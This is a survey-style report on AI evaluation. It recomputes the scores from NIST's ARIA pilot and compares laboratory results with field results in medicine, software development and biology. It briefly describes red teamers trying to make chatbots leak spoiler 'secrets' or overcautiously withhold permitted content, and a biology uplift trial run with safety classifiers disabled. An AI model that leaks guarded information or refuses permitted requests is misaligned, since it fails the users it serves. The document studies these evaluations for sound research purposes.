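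Existing reporting rules don't fit such cases well. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly count as either. NIST held a workshop on incident management in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and clearer responsibilities among the areas for future work. Developers could also help by publishing the number of agent runs in each period alongside the number of incidents. OpenAI could probably count its runs easily, but outside researchers can only count the traces agents leave on other people's websites.

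## One application tested three ways: NIST's ARIA pilot

Evaluators usually run laboratory tests and field tests on different systems, so when the results disagree, it is hard to tell whether the method or the system is the cause. NIST tested the same applications with preset prompts, red teaming and a field test in ARIA 0.1, the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues reported in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (November 2025) that five organisations had submitted seven applications, all chatbots built on large language models. NIST published detailed scores for three, which it calls Applications A, B and C.

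### Stand-ins for serious risks

The applications had harmless jobs, and each job stood in for something worse.

| Scenario | What the application does | What it must not do | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discusses TV series | Reveal plot details the user wants to avoid | Releasing private data or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggests meals and recipes | Ignore the user's diet, allergies or preferences | Serving some groups of people worse than others |
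| Pathfinder | Helps to plan trips | State false travel information confidently | Confident falsehoods in general |

*The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that NIST will not run these tests with people's personal data. The secrets are plot twists instead, which any number of testers can try to extract without hurting anyone.

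NIST used proxy tests before ARIA. Since 1996, it has tested speaker-recognition software on recorded telephone conversations instead of in banks or call centres, according to *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024). But a recorded phone call is very similar to the audio a bank's software processes, while a sitcom plot is very different from instructions for making a toxin. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests but seldom to protect the ending of a sitcom, so an application could reveal plots freely and still guard dangerous information well.

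Meal Planner seems the weakest stand-in. Recommending peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy fails that person, but showing whether the application serves some groups worse than others would take many testers from each group. Under the design document's plan, each evaluation would establish how well the scenarios approximate the underlying risks. The pilot's scores don't show this because they cover only the stand-ins.

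Each scenario came with guardrails, which define what the application may and may not tell the user. An application violates a guardrail if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content, so false refusals also count as failures.

### The three levels of testing

At the laboratory level, which NIST calls "model testing," the applications answered a fixed set of prompts: three about television, eight about meals and five about travel. The TV prompts were about *Friends*. One was a request for the plot up to the 22nd episode of season four, and the other two were questions about the love interests of Chandler and Monica, who get together at the end of that season. All eight meal prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a vegetarian guest, a nut allergy or a budget of $50.

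Red teamers had instructions to make the applications violate their guardrails or apply them too broadly. With the TV application, they could try to get a spoiler, or get it to withhold harmless facts such as which other shows the actors had been in. With Pathfinder, they might try to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

Field testers had to imagine an ordinary need, such as planning a trip, and chat until they felt they had the information they wanted. They chose the show, diet or destination themselves, and before each scenario they chatted about any topic they liked. Under the evaluation plan, neither group would know which application it was using.

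*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the scoring method by members of the NIST team, reports 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Each application therefore had at most 19 field testers. If the 19 covered all seven applications and each person used one application per scenario, the average was about eight field testers per application.

### Annotators and questionnaires

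Seven annotators read 508 dialogues from the three levels and answered set questions about them. Some worked on more than one category.

| Category | Example of what they judged | Annotators | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Whether the application violated a guardrail | 4 | 964 |
| Dialogue utility | Whether its information was out of date | 2 | 391 |
| Interaction style | Whether it came across as confident or persuasive | 2 | 100 |
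| Content characterisation | Whether the answer contained low-value information | 2 | 65 |
| Dialogue dynamics | Whether the conversation was unnatural | 2 | 62 |

The design document called for annotators to pass a quality test first and to judge only what was in the dialogue, without guessing at anyone's intentions. NIST would not tell them which level a dialogue came from, but Schwartz and colleagues admit that the text would often reveal it, since an attempt to trick a chatbot is easy to recognise.

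The most important question was whether the application had violated a guardrail. Of the 964 first judgements, 185 were yes and 445 were no. In another 111 the annotator could not tell, and in 223 the annotator never reached the question because they had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to the previous one. More than a third of the first judgements gave no verdict. NIST also reports a calibrated set of 267 decisions, with 49 violations and no undecided cases. Violations made up 29% of the clear verdicts in the first set and 18% in the calibrated set. The sets differ in size, so some of that drop may come from which dialogues are in each.

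Testers also filled in questionnaires. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks took. Field testers rated the application on seven-point scales, such as "unhelpful" to "helpful", and said how strongly they agreed that it had given them spoilers, unsuitable food or false travel information. NIST also asked them whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to watch the show, cook the meal or take the trip.

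### Recomputing the index

NIST combined these answers in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The index is a "measurement tree" with individual answers at the bottom, and each point above them summarises the points directly below it. In the pilot, the top of the tree was a single score for validity and reliability, meaning roughly whether the application did its job and did so consistently.

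The published scores fit four steps, starting from the score for each question:

1. Average the annotators' questions within each level of testing.
2. Take the median of the field testers' questions, and the average of the red teamers'.
3. Average the annotators' result and the testers' result to get the score for that level. Model testing has only annotators.
4. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

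In the field, Application B scored 2.29, 1.67, 3.26, 4.11, 3.06, 3.28 and 7.42 on the annotators' seven questions, an average of 3.58. On the testers' five questions, it scored 5.00 for unhelpful, 1.67 for inaccurate, 5.00 for incomplete, 5.00 for dissatisfying and 0 for spoilers, a median of 5.00. The average of 3.58 and 5.00 is 4.29, which is B's overall score because it is higher than the scores for B's other two levels.

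| | A (Pathfinder) | B (TV Spoilers) | C (Meal Planner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model testing** | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| **Red teaming** | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| **Field testing** | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall** | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

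The four steps reproduce every figure in this table to within 0.01 and agree with the method text, which is slightly less specific. Greenberg and colleagues list a maximum at the top, averages below it, and "mean, median (field testing only)" further down, but don't specify which field answers get the median. The scores show that the annotators' answers were averaged. The median of their seven questions for B would have been 3.26, but the published figure is 3.58, the average. Red teamers contributed only two questions, for which the median and average are the same.

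Using a median instead of an average changes B's result. The average for the testers' five questions would have been 3.33, which would have lowered the field score to 3.46. Red teaming would then have been B's worst level, and B's overall score would have been 3.55.

NIST warns that comparisons between applications are "not meaningful" because each application had a different task and the scores have no error bars. The bottom row therefore does not show that C is more than twice as risky as A.

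Even with identical tasks, the order would be unclear. Greenberg and colleagues rank one tree below another only if it scores no higher at *every* point. A scores lower than B overall, but A's field testers gave it 3.33 for inaccuracy and B's gave 1.67, so neither tree ranks below the other. This rule makes it harder for a developer to raise an application's ranking by improving one number, but it will also leave many pairs of applications unranked.

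### Application C: worse on preset prompts

Comparing one application's scores down a column is more informative. Application C scored 6.30 on preset prompts and 2.80 in the field, so anyone who saw only the laboratory result would have expected much worse conversations than the testers had.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the model may have performed poorly on single automated prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled real meal planning. The first reason can't explain much of the gap, because annotators also read the field dialogues and scored them at only 3.56.

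The prompts look like a better explanation. Several make little sense alone, such as a question about whether the ingredients should include cheese. If an application received it without the earlier conversation, it could not identify the ingredients in question. C's two worst scores in model testing were 9.00 for not operating as claimed and 7.00 for not addressing the query, compared with 1.88 and 2.92 in the field. These scores suggest that C hardly worked on some prompts. Chance may have contributed too, since the whole 6.30 comes from a script of eight prompts about the same barbecue. Greenberg and colleagues also point to the small samples.

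### Application B: no spoilers, lukewarm users

Application B's score went the other way, rising from 2.29 on preset prompts to 4.29 in the field. Part of the increase comes from extra questions in the field score, although it looks like the danger the pilot was supposed to reveal, an application that passes in the laboratory but disappoints its users. Annotators answered the same five questions at all three levels, and the field score adds two more from annotators and five from testers. Averaging only the five shared questions gives a fairer comparison.

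| Five shared questions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.04 | 3.74 | 3.41 |
| Field testing | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

C's gap remains large after this check, but B's shrinks from 2.00 points to 0.59. The other 1.41 points come from questions that nobody asked in model testing. The annotators' two extra questions add about 0.70 points, mostly because of a score of 7.42 for low-value information, and the testers' answers add about 0.71. The testers' opinion is still useful, and preset prompts could not have supplied it. But neither addition is evidence that B behaved much worse with real people than with a script, because model testing has no matching answers to compare.

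B's score of 5.00 means the typical tester was neutral about whether it was helpful, complete and satisfying, because 5.00 is the midpoint of a seven-point scale converted to run from 0 to 10. Its score of 0 for spoilers means the typical tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed any. This conversion fits all of A's and B's field questionnaire scores, but two of C's, 2.03 and 3.59, match no point on the scale, so NIST must have calculated those differently.

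B may have been too cautious. A chatbot that avoids spoilers by saying very little would get these ratings, and annotators could still mark it down for withholding permitted content. They gave B's field dialogues 3.26 for guardrail violations. B may also have revealed some plot details that the testers didn't notice, because people who haven't seen a show can't always recognise a spoiler.

### What the index leaves out

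CoRIx scores are described as risk scores, but they don't combine the probability of a harmful event with how bad it would be. Every question in a branch counts equally. In C's field test, a recipe that could trigger an allergy and a recipe padded with useless information would each affect only one of the annotators' seven questions. If the score for guardrail violations rose from 0 to 10, the field score would rise by only 0.71.

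A serious failure can leave the testers' median unchanged. If all of B's field testers had strongly agreed that it revealed spoilers, and had answered everything else as they did, the five scores would be 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 10, and the median would still be 5.00. Unless the annotators also changed their judgements, B's overall score would stay at 4.29, even though it had failed at the one thing it was meant to do. A median is a poor way to combine different questions when one of them is about safety, although it is sensible for limiting the effect of a few odd answers from individual people.

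A few of the annotators' scores also look odd. For low-value information, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming, and they scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in the field. Independent judgements of three different chatbots are unlikely to agree so closely. Annotators made only 65 annotations in that whole category, so NIST may have filled gaps in the data with an average from all the applications. Greenberg and colleagues list superfluous content and unnatural dialogue among the risks that recur across applications. The scores for unnatural dialogue are also nearly identical (4.98, 5.00 and 4.88), so this finding needs confirmation from more data.

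### Letting the worst level decide

Taking the maximum across the three levels is a cautious rule. Averaging them would have diluted B's field result, giving an overall score of 3.38, and would have let a developer offset users' bad experiences with good answers to a script. If a system could seriously hurt somebody, it seems right to investigate after a bad result at any one level.

But the maximum also picks out the noisiest level. C's overall score of 6.30 depends entirely on its eight preset prompts, and would have stayed the same even if the red teamers' and field testers' conversations had been considerably worse. Without model testing, C's score would have been 3.39.

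Measurement error raises the highest of several scores, on average. Suppose an application's true score is 3 at all three levels, and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the three scores will average about 3.85. Halving the error would lower that to about 3.4. An application given a small, noisy test would therefore tend to get a worse (higher) score than an equally good one given a larger test. NIST could keep the cautious rule and reduce this problem by requiring a minimum amount of data at each level, or by reporting the probability that the level with the worst score is truly the worst.

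### How realistic the field test was

The evaluation plan fairly describes field testing as taking place in "pseudo-real world conditions". The testers were to be volunteers from the federal government, who are unlikely to represent everyone who uses a meal planner. They used NIST's interface and knew they were taking part in a study.

The testers also had little at stake. A tester with a nut allergy could read a dangerous recipe and answer the questionnaire without eating the meal. The question about whether they would cook the recommended meal comes closest to measuring an impact, but people don't always do what they intend, and NIST left that question out of the index. The pilot also could not detect effects that build up over weeks, such as growing trust in an unreliable travel planner. The rules required applications to start afresh in every session, and Schwartz and colleagues put the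 long-term modelling of users outside ARIA's scope.

The pilot also didn't measure base rates. Everyone in the TV scenario had instructions to avoid spoilers, so the results can't show what share of a real chatbot's users care about spoilers.

Within those limits, the field test let testers ask about whatever they liked, and let NIST compare what annotators found in a conversation with what the tester had noticed. Neither preset prompts nor red teaming allowed this. Annotators gave C's field dialogues 5.12 for out-of-date information, while its testers gave it 2.03 for inaccuracy. The two questions aren't the same, but the difference suggests that some testers didn't notice when C's information was old.

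### Planned improvements and later work

NIST regards the pilot as a first attempt, and its report lists several changes it wants to make:

- deciding which questions feed the index while writing them
- giving some indicators more weight than others
- testing applications in a wider range of contexts
- measuring uncertainty and carrying it up through the tree
- finding better ways to combine different kinds of data
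- working out the mathematics of measurement trees, including statistical comparisons between them

The first change would fix a weakness in the pilot. NIST matched its questions to the index only after testing, when it could already have seen the answers. Nothing suggests that NIST chose questions to favour anyone, but a company scoring its own product this way could easily do so. Weights would let a guardrail violation count for more than padding.

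Greenberg and colleagues are considering ways to estimate uncertainty, such as bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the existing data to find out how much a score varies. This would show how sensitive C's score of 6.30 is to the particular data collected, but not how C would handle a request missing from those data, such as one for a curry. They also want to validate the index, which would mean checking it against something outside the tree, such as problems that users later run into.

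NIST originally planned for CoRIx to cover all seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its risk management framework, but the pilot covered only one. In the GovCIO Media & Research article *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, says that a single number often isn't enough to describe a complex system. The article adds that ARIA is not a certification programme, and that later versions will let agencies and industries tailor the scores to their own risk tolerance. Tailoring makes sense, since a hospital and a TV guide can't tolerate the same errors, but it would also let developers choose a rule that makes their scores look better. C's developer, for example, could average the three levels and report 4.16 instead of 6.30.

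The 2024 evaluation plan scheduled a first full evaluation for spring 2025, and Schwartz and colleagues expected the finished programme to have hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers. NIST does not appear to have published results from a full evaluation. The programme's web page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists planning documents, software and workshop materials but no evaluation after the pilot. It also doesn't list the anonymised dialogues, although the design document included a plan to release them after each series. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic of the trees but can't read the dialogues to see whether they agree with the annotators.

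On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. An organisation that follows it will still need to recruit testers and annotators, and the pilot's scores are a good reason to recruit more than NIST did.

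## Where laboratory and field results have been compared

ARIA's testers chatted about television and barbecues. Other researchers have compared laboratory results with what happened when people used AI for harder tasks: diagnosing illnesses, treating patients, writing software and doing biology experiments. In three of these four areas, people benefited far less than the laboratory results suggested.

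### Medical advice for the public

The widest gap comes from a randomised study of medical advice, with 1,298 participants, that Bean and others at Oxford published in 2026. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that, in this study, language models tested alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while members of the public using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. The study is separate from the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues.

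The models were the same, so the drop of at least 60 percentage points must have arisen in the conversations with users. Users needn't be very careless to cause a drop that large. Suppose they mention everything that matters 70% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and users pick it out of the answer and believe it half the time. The chance that all three steps go well is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.50, or about 33%.

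*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that evaluators usually test models on well-formed cases, after someone has already done the hard part of turning a patient's complaint into one. Doctors do that work by taking a history, which a model given a complete written scenario does not have to do. The paper cites an old study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the history agreed with the final diagnosis for 66 of them.

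The participants worked from scenarios rather than their own symptoms, so even the lower figure is not quite a field result. A person with real chest pain might describe it better than a volunteer would, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

Simulated patients are a cheap way to look for this problem before release. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a language model played patients talking to triage chatbots for services in Kenya, South Africa and India. These chatbots advise people how urgently they need care. The researchers based the simulated patients on real conversations and asked the local teams to check them. The simulation exposed unsafe behaviour, which the developers addressed by adding rules to the prompt and repairing the software around the model. The researchers still expect some failures to get through, because real conversations are longer and more varied and real users differ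 in language and literacy. They therefore want live monitoring as well, and want developers to recheck the repairs whenever the model changes.

The results also call for caution because the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the patients and graded the conversations, and because a single clinician had set the correct answers in two of the countries. A language model may also communicate better than most real patients. If it answers every question fully and never misreads the advice, it won't reproduce the loss in the Oxford study. A developer could program it to forget and misunderstand as often as real people do, but would first have to find out how often that is.

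### Support for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the notes as the officer writes them. It shows a green light if it finds no problem and a yellow one for moderate concerns. A red alert pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

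Before the main study, Penda's own reviewers audited 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version of the tool. They rated 85 of the outputs above neutral, 14 neutral and none harmful, and one case had too little documentation to judge. But officers used that version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions.

Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically and, from 30 January to 18 April 2025, gave it to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers about 40,000 visits. (The abstract gives 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits.

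| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first month's figures for diagnosis and treatment are too uncertain to rule out no effect. The later reductions are clearer and quite large in absolute terms. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%.

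The underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, did not change between the two periods. Penda ran the tool in the background for officers who didn't have it, so that it could count unresolved red alerts in both groups. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda's staff watched officers at work and found that the tool was often slow because many people were using it at once, a problem that had not come up in testing before release. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Managers coached the officers and told each one how they compared with their peers. Unresolved red alerts then fell to 20% of visits among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

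Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the doctors rated only what the officers had written down, and AI Consult comments on what they write. Doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

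A trial of patients' outcomes began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without an AI tool, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. The trial was published on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

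After adjustment for clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with the tool, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either. The adjusted and unadjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the clinics split their patients so unevenly between the two groups. One supplied 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI group, and another supplied 24 and 329. The trial's estimate of the tool's effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

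This doesn't contradict the earlier study. If the tool reduced treatment failures by 13%, as much as it had reduced treatment errors, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. By the usual rule of thumb, a trial would need more than 40,000 patients per group to detect that. Agweyu and colleagues did find better diagnoses and treatment plans when experts reviewed 2,000 sets of notes. They also found that spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, a benefit that a test of medical accuracy would have missed. The language model cost about 4 cents per patient.

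Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers followed only 19.5% of them in full and ignored 23.2%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its result is probably a better guide to what an ordinary clinic would get than Penda's result with coaching.

### Experienced software developers

In software, two laboratory experiments with set tasks found speedups of 56% and 21% from using AI. In the first, programmers wrote a basic web server that had to pass automatic checks they could see. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wanted to know whether such results held for professionals working on their own projects.

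Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

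The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still thought it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. A survey of satisfied users would therefore have wrongly indicated that AI saved time, as the experiments with set tasks did.

Becker and colleagues went through 143 hours of screen recordings and other data to test 20 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing conclusive on the rest. Many of the supported factors were specific to the setting. A developer who knows a project thoroughly has less to gain from help, and a new feature in a million-line codebase looks much less like a model's training data than a small web server does.

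METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

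METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

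Holding tasks back can make an experiment understate how much time AI saves. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 tasks, all of equal length, and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds 20 of the tasks that AI speeds up, only 20 of the remaining 80 benefit, and the experiment will measure a saving of 12.5%.

METR has also tried other methods, which tend to overstate how much AI helps. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. In March 2025, METR was midway through the experiment in which developers were slower with AI but thought they were faster. Value is different from speed, but METR also doubts that the gains were as large as people estimated, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates. In another study, METR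 (2026) had a language model review 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using a coding agent and estimate how long the work would have taken them without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a soft upper bound. The transcripts include only jobs that people chose to give to the agent, presumably the ones it was good at.

The 19% slowdown found in the first experiment no longer describes AI coding tools, because later data lean towards a speedup and developers have since moved to much stronger models. The experiment is still good evidence that results on a set task and users' own impressions can both be wrong about the same tool.

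### Novices in a biology laboratory

A laboratory result on misuse is a false alarm if it overstates how much AI helps people, and dangerous if it understates that help. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use the models' knowledge to get results at a laboratory bench.

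In one trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model part of the work of making a virus. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from three companies, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had access only to the internet. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did.

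Benchmark scores and completion rates are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Forecasts allow a fairer comparison. In a companion study, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it. They overestimated both rates and expected AI to have a large effect, which did not appear.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results favoured the AI group. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that AI made success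 on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so this evidence doesn't rule out a doubling.

Part of the gap seems to come from how people used the models. Experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language, and experts can recognise wrong answers that novices often miss. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Those who used the models most did no better on the cell-culture task than those who used them least. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than from a description. The models also contributed to the gap, since they often gave wrong answers in one of the tasks.

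As the weeks passed, participants who had the AI models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those who didn't have them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

This trial is also becoming outdated. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, because both the models and people's skill with them are improving. The trial mainly used models from mid-2025, and OpenAI released a newer one while it was running. A developer assessing a model released in December 2026 would need a new trial.

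### Five causes of the gaps

The same few causes recur across these studies, usually more than one at a time.

| | Laboratory result | Result with people | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 94.9% correct | Under 34.5% correct | Users |
| AI Consult | 85 of 100 outputs above neutral | 13% fewer treatment errors, no clear change in treatment failure | Workflow, baseline |
| Programming, early 2025 | 21% and 56% speedups | 19% slowdown | Population, baseline |
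| Biology | Models beat experts | 5.2% completion with AI, 6.6% without | Users, population |

*Users* cause a gap when they leave out facts, ask the wrong question or don't recognise a good answer. *Population* covers any mismatch between the people or tasks in the test and those in real use, such as using exam questions for experts to test how well a system meets the needs of novices.

*Workflow* means everything around the system that determines whether its output has any effect. At Penda, this included slow software and officers who completed their notes after the patient had left to collect the medicine, when even a correct warning came too late to help.

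The baseline against which AI was compared was high in two of these studies. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult may have had less to improve at Penda than it would in other clinics, because of Penda's regular audits and feedback. The developers in Becker's study were unusually hard to help because they knew their code so well.

An *outdated model* causes a gap when the evidence is about a version people no longer use. The Epic sepsis model is a much-cited older case. Epic, which makes hospital records software, designed it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested it in 2021, and *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI, treats the episode as the standard example of pre-release tests failing to reveal problems in practice. Epic revised the model in 2022 and 2023. The 2021 result still shows the risk of relying on a developer's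 figures, but anyone choosing a sepsis alarm today would need results for the current version.

This problem is more common with language models. Paskov and colleagues rated nine difficulties of uplift trials by how specific each one is to language models, and only a model that changes during the study got the highest rating.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) sorts the causes differently and adds another, mistaking short-term or AI-assisted performance for lasting ability. These studies could hardly detect that mistake, because none of the experiments followed the same people for more than a few months. The only relevant evidence, from Penda, is encouraging. Among officers who used the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, so they seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

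### Gaps that a better laboratory test could close

The gap in medical advice is probably the easiest to find before release, since the lower figure came from a controlled study that used scenarios. A developer could run a smaller version of that study in a few days. With 100 people, a success rate near 34% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, easily small enough to distinguish it from 95%.

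Biology is harder because novices may use a model poorly or lack hands-on skill, and the two losses are mixed together. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a design that could help to separate them. With a model's help, novices answer benchmark questions, including questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Hong and colleagues discuss. If novices do much worse than the model alone, the loss comes from how they use it. If they do about as well as the model on screen but fail at the bench, they lack hands-on skill, which only a physical laboratory can measure.

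A better test of AI coding tools would have to use real tasks from mature projects and have the maintainers judge the results. Kapoor and colleagues mention checks like this, where maintainers decide whether they would accept an AI system's solutions to benchmark problems. These checks would catch code that passes automatic checks but falls below a project's standards. They wouldn't measure the time a developer spends explaining the task to the tool and correcting its output, so measuring speed still requires timing developers as they work.

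A simple technical test with hundreds of simultaneous requests would have revealed the slowness at Penda. Earlier testing had caught a related fault, in which acknowledging one red alert could set off another. Tests on written cases could not have shown that officers would ignore good advice or that coaching would change this, and no laboratory test could have measured whether patients recovered.

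Sometimes a laboratory test only needs to measure something different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of models that developers had trained to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A benchmark that tested for those errors could presumably have found them before release, so the report seems too pessimistic in treating this case as evidence that some harms appear only in deployment.

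### Whether these cases are typical

These studies may have become well known because their results were surprising. Results that match expectations attract less attention. Suppose researchers make 200 comparisons and only 20 find a large gap. If they publish all 20 and only 10 of the others, two-thirds of the published comparisons will show a large gap, although only a tenth of all comparisons did.

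The objection is valid for the question of how often laboratory tests exaggerate, and by how much. Averaging the four areas above wouldn't show how much they usually do, because the cases weren't a random sample and they measure different things. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that a system can score high in the laboratory and still perform poorly in use, because one sound study is enough to establish that.

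Benchmarks can also understate what a system can do, as Kapoor and colleagues explain. An agent may fail a task because of a CAPTCHA that a person could have solved for it in seconds. Benchmarks run on limited budgets, while a company with a valuable problem can pay for an agent to work for days. For the same reasons, a laboratory test can underestimate dangerous abilities as well as useful ones.

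Studies that report every comparison they made are a better guide. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis from October, pools experiments on people working with AI. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 70th percentile. But in the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The loss in the Oxford study therefore looks like an extreme case of a common pattern.

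Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average predicts little about any one product. The comparison is also a little unfair to the combination, because chance tends to inflate the higher of two noisy scores. And a meta-analysis can include only the experiments that people made public.

Williams and colleagues have the best record of forecasting how one company's models will behave. They replayed real ChatGPT conversations with new models before release. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, which makes it hard to select flattering results. Across 60 combinations of a type of misbehaviour and a model release, including some from two earlier models analysed in retrospect, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

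The high correlation mostly means that the forecasts put common and rare misbehaviours in the right order, since it would have been 1 even if every forecast had been exactly five times too high. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, instead of 21, if the replay had matched the live product exactly. There may be a limit to how much such forecasts can improve, because rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. The data exclude business customers and conversations with attached files.

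GitHub's experience with Copilot, its coding assistant, was less encouraging. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares laboratory scores with live A/B results in 18 selected pairings of metrics, without dropping nonsignificant results. None of the correlations it shows was significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and one changed sign between two phases of development. The authors conclude that they don't have a validated way to rank versions before a live test.

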